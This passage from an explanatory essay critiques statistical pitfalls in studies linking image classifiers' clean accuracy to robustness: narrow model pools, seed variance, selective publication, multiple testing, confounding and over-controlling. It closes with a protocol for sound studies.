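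If clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points across a pool of models, and each extra point comes with one extra point of accuracy under the shift, a correlation of 0.9 leaves a typical prediction error of 3.9 points. In a narrower pool with a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error is the same, but the differences that a developer wants to predict are now smaller than the error. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the model with higher clean accuracy in a random pair is also better under the shift 86% of the time in the wide pool and 65% of the time in the narrow one.

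Developers choosing among today's leading models are usually in the second situation. Statisticians can use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation in a wider pool from a narrow one, but that wouldn't help these developers. They need the typical error in points and the correlation among models like those they are considering.

Luck in training can also mislead, because training the same network with a different random seed slightly changes its weights and accuracy. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments 100 times each to measure this variation. They found that an image classifier's average accuracy didn't predict how much its results varied between runs, so a high average doesn't mean the next run will be close to it.

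Random variation between training runs can weaken a measured correlation. Suppose the clean accuracies of leading models have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and retraining alone produces a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Retraining then accounts for 36% of the variance. If this variation doesn't carry over to shifted images, a true correlation of 0.9 between the average scores of different designs would appear as 0.72 with one run each. Training every design several times and averaging the results would reduce this error. Someone using a particular downloaded network can ignore this variation, because they will deploy the exact weights they tested.

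### Models that someone chose to publish

Developers tend to publish a model because it is very accurate or very robust, and models that are neither usually stay unpublished. This can make accuracy and robustness appear to trade off among published models even if they don't among all trained models.

Suppose accuracy and robustness are unrelated across thousands of trained models, and developers publish only those that score more than one standard deviation above average on at least one of the two. They would publish 29% of the models, and among those the correlation between accuracy and robustness would be −0.57, because a published model with mediocre accuracy must be robust.

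The effect of selection on the correlation depends heavily on the rule for publishing models. If developers published only models with high scores on both clean accuracy and robustness, unrelated scores would stay unrelated. The same would be true if they selected on robustness alone, roughly as in a leaderboard ranked by adversarial accuracy, but a real correlation would shrink because the range of robustness would be narrower. Fitting a line through an accuracy-robustness frontier is an extreme form of selection on both scores.

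*BenchScope* (2026) examines 188 language models that have public scores on every part of a leaderboard. Among them, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories) have a rank correlation of −0.635. Across the full leaderboard, all 15 pairs of benchmarks, including this one, are positively correlated. Differences in model size between the subset and the full leaderboard explain most of the reversal.

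The 95% interval for the negative correlation runs from −0.714 to −0.540, well below zero. Resampling shows how much a result might vary among similar collections of models, but neither it nor a tiny p-value can show whether the whole collection is unusual.

Researchers can avoid much of this by fixing a rule for which models to include before they look at any robustness scores. For example, they could include every ImageNet classifier in one software library on a given date. But library maintainers also prefer good models, so it is safer to test every network in a complete grid of designs, including the failures, as researchers did with all 6,466 designs in NAS-Bench-201. Such a grid takes far more computation, and its networks are usually small. If the library and the grid give the same result, selection is less likely to explain it.

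### Many chances to find something

Hesse and colleagues test all 36 pairs of their nine properties at the 5% level. If no two properties were related, we would still expect about two pairs to look significant, and the chance of at least one would be 84%, assuming independent tests. They also give separate correlations for six subgroups of models, which adds 216 tests and, in that case, about 11 more expected false findings.

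The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 36 pairs, each one has to reach p < 0.0014. This requires a correlation of at least 0.18 for 326 independent models, or at least 0.51 for 36 effective models. With 36 effective models, the correlation of 0.44 between clean accuracy and attack robustness would no longer be significant. The correction is probably too strict for this pair, since researchers had argued about it for years and would have tested it anyway, but it is sensible for a correlation that someone noticed only after looking through the whole table.

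The comparisons of training methods in the same study need more caution. Its main results table marks differences with one to three asterisks, and one asterisk means only p < 0.2. There are twelve comparisons on eight properties (leaving out the number of parameters), which makes 96 tests. If no method had any effect, about 19 of them would still get at least one asterisk by chance. The reported drop in corruption robustness from semi-supervised training has only one asterisk.

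Trying many predictors on a small pool is even riskier. If someone tests 40 useless properties on 18 independent models, the best one will have a correlation with robustness above 0.55 about half the time. Reported alone, that correlation would have a p-value of about 0.02. Shuffling the robustness scores among the models and repeating the entire search shows how well the best of 40 useless predictors tends to do. An even better check is to choose the predictor on some model families and test it once on the others. A predictor that did well by chance will usually fail this test, but it might pass on new models closely related to the ones used to choose it.

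### What else changed along with accuracy?

A confounder is something that affects both scores and so creates a link between them. Training data, the training recipe, image resolution and release date can all do this. In the following invented pool, clean accuracy and robustness are unrelated within each generation of models:

| Generation | Clean accuracy, mean ± SD | Robustness score, mean ± SD |
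|---|---|---|
| Older models | 74 ± 2 | 30 ± 5 |
| Newer models | 82 ± 2 | 45 ± 5 |

When models from the different generations are combined in equal numbers, clean accuracy and robustness have a correlation of 0.74. If the trends within the generations run the other way, this is Simpson's paradox. Someone choosing from the mixed list can still use clean accuracy, because it indicates which generation a model belongs to. But a developer who raises the accuracy of a newer model shouldn't expect any gain in robustness.

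Researchers can respond by comparing matched models. To compare convolutional networks with transformers, Hesse and colleagues left out convolutional networks from before 2020 and paired the rest with transformers that differed by at most a million parameters. Both groups of 46 models had an average clean accuracy of 0.81, so clean accuracy can't explain why the transformers kept more of their accuracy on corrupted images (0.69 against 0.62). The groups may still differ in other ways, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they had less control over this comparison than over their others.

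Published models can rarely be matched on everything. In the same study, a larger share of the newer transformers were trained on ImageNet-21k, while most of the convolutional networks were trained on the smaller ImageNet. A difference between the two groups' correlations could therefore come from the training data rather than the architecture.

### The study of 56 ResNet-50s

Several studies had found that detectors of unfamiliar images work better when they use more accurate networks, and this link is widely accepted. A classifier trained on ImageNet has to give every picture one of its 1,000 labels, even a picture of something absent from its training data. A detector is a rule that uses the network's outputs or internal values to flag such pictures.

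Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) suspected in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that confounders explained this, because earlier studies had mixed architectures, model sizes or training datasets. They therefore used 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, that differ only in how they were trained: normally, against attacks, with various augmentations, by contrastive learning or with newer recipes, plus one type with random filters. They tested each network with 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images, from species that look like ImageNet classes to handwritten digits.

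Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Detection tended to improve with clean accuracy among networks up to the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38, and to get slightly worse among those above it, with a correlation of −0.08. Over the whole range, the correlation was 0.04.

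The training methods may explain both halves. Most of the networks below the baseline had adversarial training. In one series trained with increasingly strong attacks, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2% while average AUROC fell from about 89% to 74%. The networks above the baseline include ones trained with methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images. According to Krumpl and colleagues, these methods compress the internal values that many detectors rely on. The decline was pronounced for the detectors SCALE and ReAct and absent for KLM.

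Fixing the architecture removed confounding from architecture and size, but not from the training recipe, which still changes accuracy and detection together. The results show that clean accuracy is a poor guide among differently trained ResNet-50s, but this may not hold in a pool of networks of many sizes, where larger networks might be both more accurate and better at detection.

The study's p-values also need care. Krumpl and colleagues report p ≪ 0.001 for the overall correlation of 0.04, but with 56 independent networks the p-value would be about 0.77. The calculation probably treated all 9,408 combinations of network, detector and test set (56 × 21 × 8) as separate observations, which raises the same problem as related models because there are still only 56 networks.

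Pooling the combinations would also make the correlations smaller. Clean accuracy is a property of the network, so it can't predict differences between detectors or test sets. In the paper's breakdown of the variance, the type of test set accounts for 34% and the interaction between network and detector for 21%, far more than the network alone. If the network alone accounts for less than 21%, no property of the network could have a pooled Pearson correlation above √0.21, or about 0.46. A correlation of 0.38 is therefore stronger than it looks. Averaging each network's results first and then correlating the 56 pairs of numbers would avoid both problems.

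### Controlling for too much

Partial correlation is useful when the quantity held fixed is a confounder, but if that quantity is a step in how one variable causes the other, controlling for it removes the effect researchers are looking for.

Suppose larger networks have higher clean accuracy, which improves their accuracy on shifted images, and size has no other influence. If clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with both size and shifted accuracy, then size and shifted accuracy have a correlation of 0.64. Controlling for clean accuracy reduces this to zero, but replacing a small network with a large one still improves accuracy on shifted images.

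The partial correlation of −0.358 between size and shifted accuracy that Dünkel and colleagues report for the DeiT3 family in CNS-Bench is of this kind. They conclude that higher clean accuracy explains the gains of larger models, and that the extra parameters don't. But DeiT3 models get their higher clean accuracy at least partly *from* being larger:

| DeiT3 model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the strongest setting (%) |
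|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 | 81.3 | 77 |
| Medium | 39 | 82.9 | 78 |
| Base | 87 | 83.7 | 79 |
| Large | 304 | 84.6 | 80 |
| Huge | 632 | 85.1 | 81 |

The largest model scores four points higher than the smallest under the strongest changes. The partial correlation measures only whether size helps beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

Even for that question, the minus sign means little. A linear fit on clean accuracy predicts each figure in the last column to within 0.4 points, leaving almost nothing for size to explain. The partial correlation calculated from this table is about +0.9, but rounding errors of less than half a point could make it negative. Dünkel and colleagues call their value of −0.358 significant, but a correlation that small would need about 32 independent observations to be significant. They presumably counted results from many shifts and strengths separately, although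 all the results come from the same five models. Five independent models would give a 95% interval from −0.98 to 0.92.

A partial correlation can also differ from one model to the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other datasets for the same task. They used both a straight line and a flexible curve to remove the part of each score explained by accuracy on the original task, then correlated what was left. The same two test sets could have a strongly positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Some of these correlations may be noise, because checkpoints from one training run are similar to each other, but the results don't support treating a partial correlation as a fixed property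 of two tests.

Which variables to control for depends on the question. Someone choosing from a list of existing models needs the correlation without controls, measured across similar models. Someone who wants to know whether a change in training makes models more robust should control for what developers decided beforehand, such as the data and the architecture, but not for anything the change affects, such as clean accuracy.

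### A protocol for a sound study

1. State whether the aim is to choose among existing models or to find out what makes models robust, and name the main correlation in advance.
2. Fix the rule for including models before looking at their robustness scores. Record each model's family, training data, recipe, image resolution and release date.
3. Test all models with the same software, and check at least one member of each family against an independent result.
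4. Average repeated results for each model first, so that every model counts once.
5. Plot the scores. Report the typical prediction error in points and the correlation both over the full pool and among models whose clean accuracies are within about two points of each other.
6. Report the number of families next to the number of models, and compute intervals by resampling whole families.
7. Leave out one family at a time and report the largest change in the correlation.
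8. For questions about causes, compare matched models that differ in one respect, and explain why each control variable isn't itself a result of that difference.
9. Correct for the number of correlations tested, and confirm any surprising one on families that played no part in finding it.
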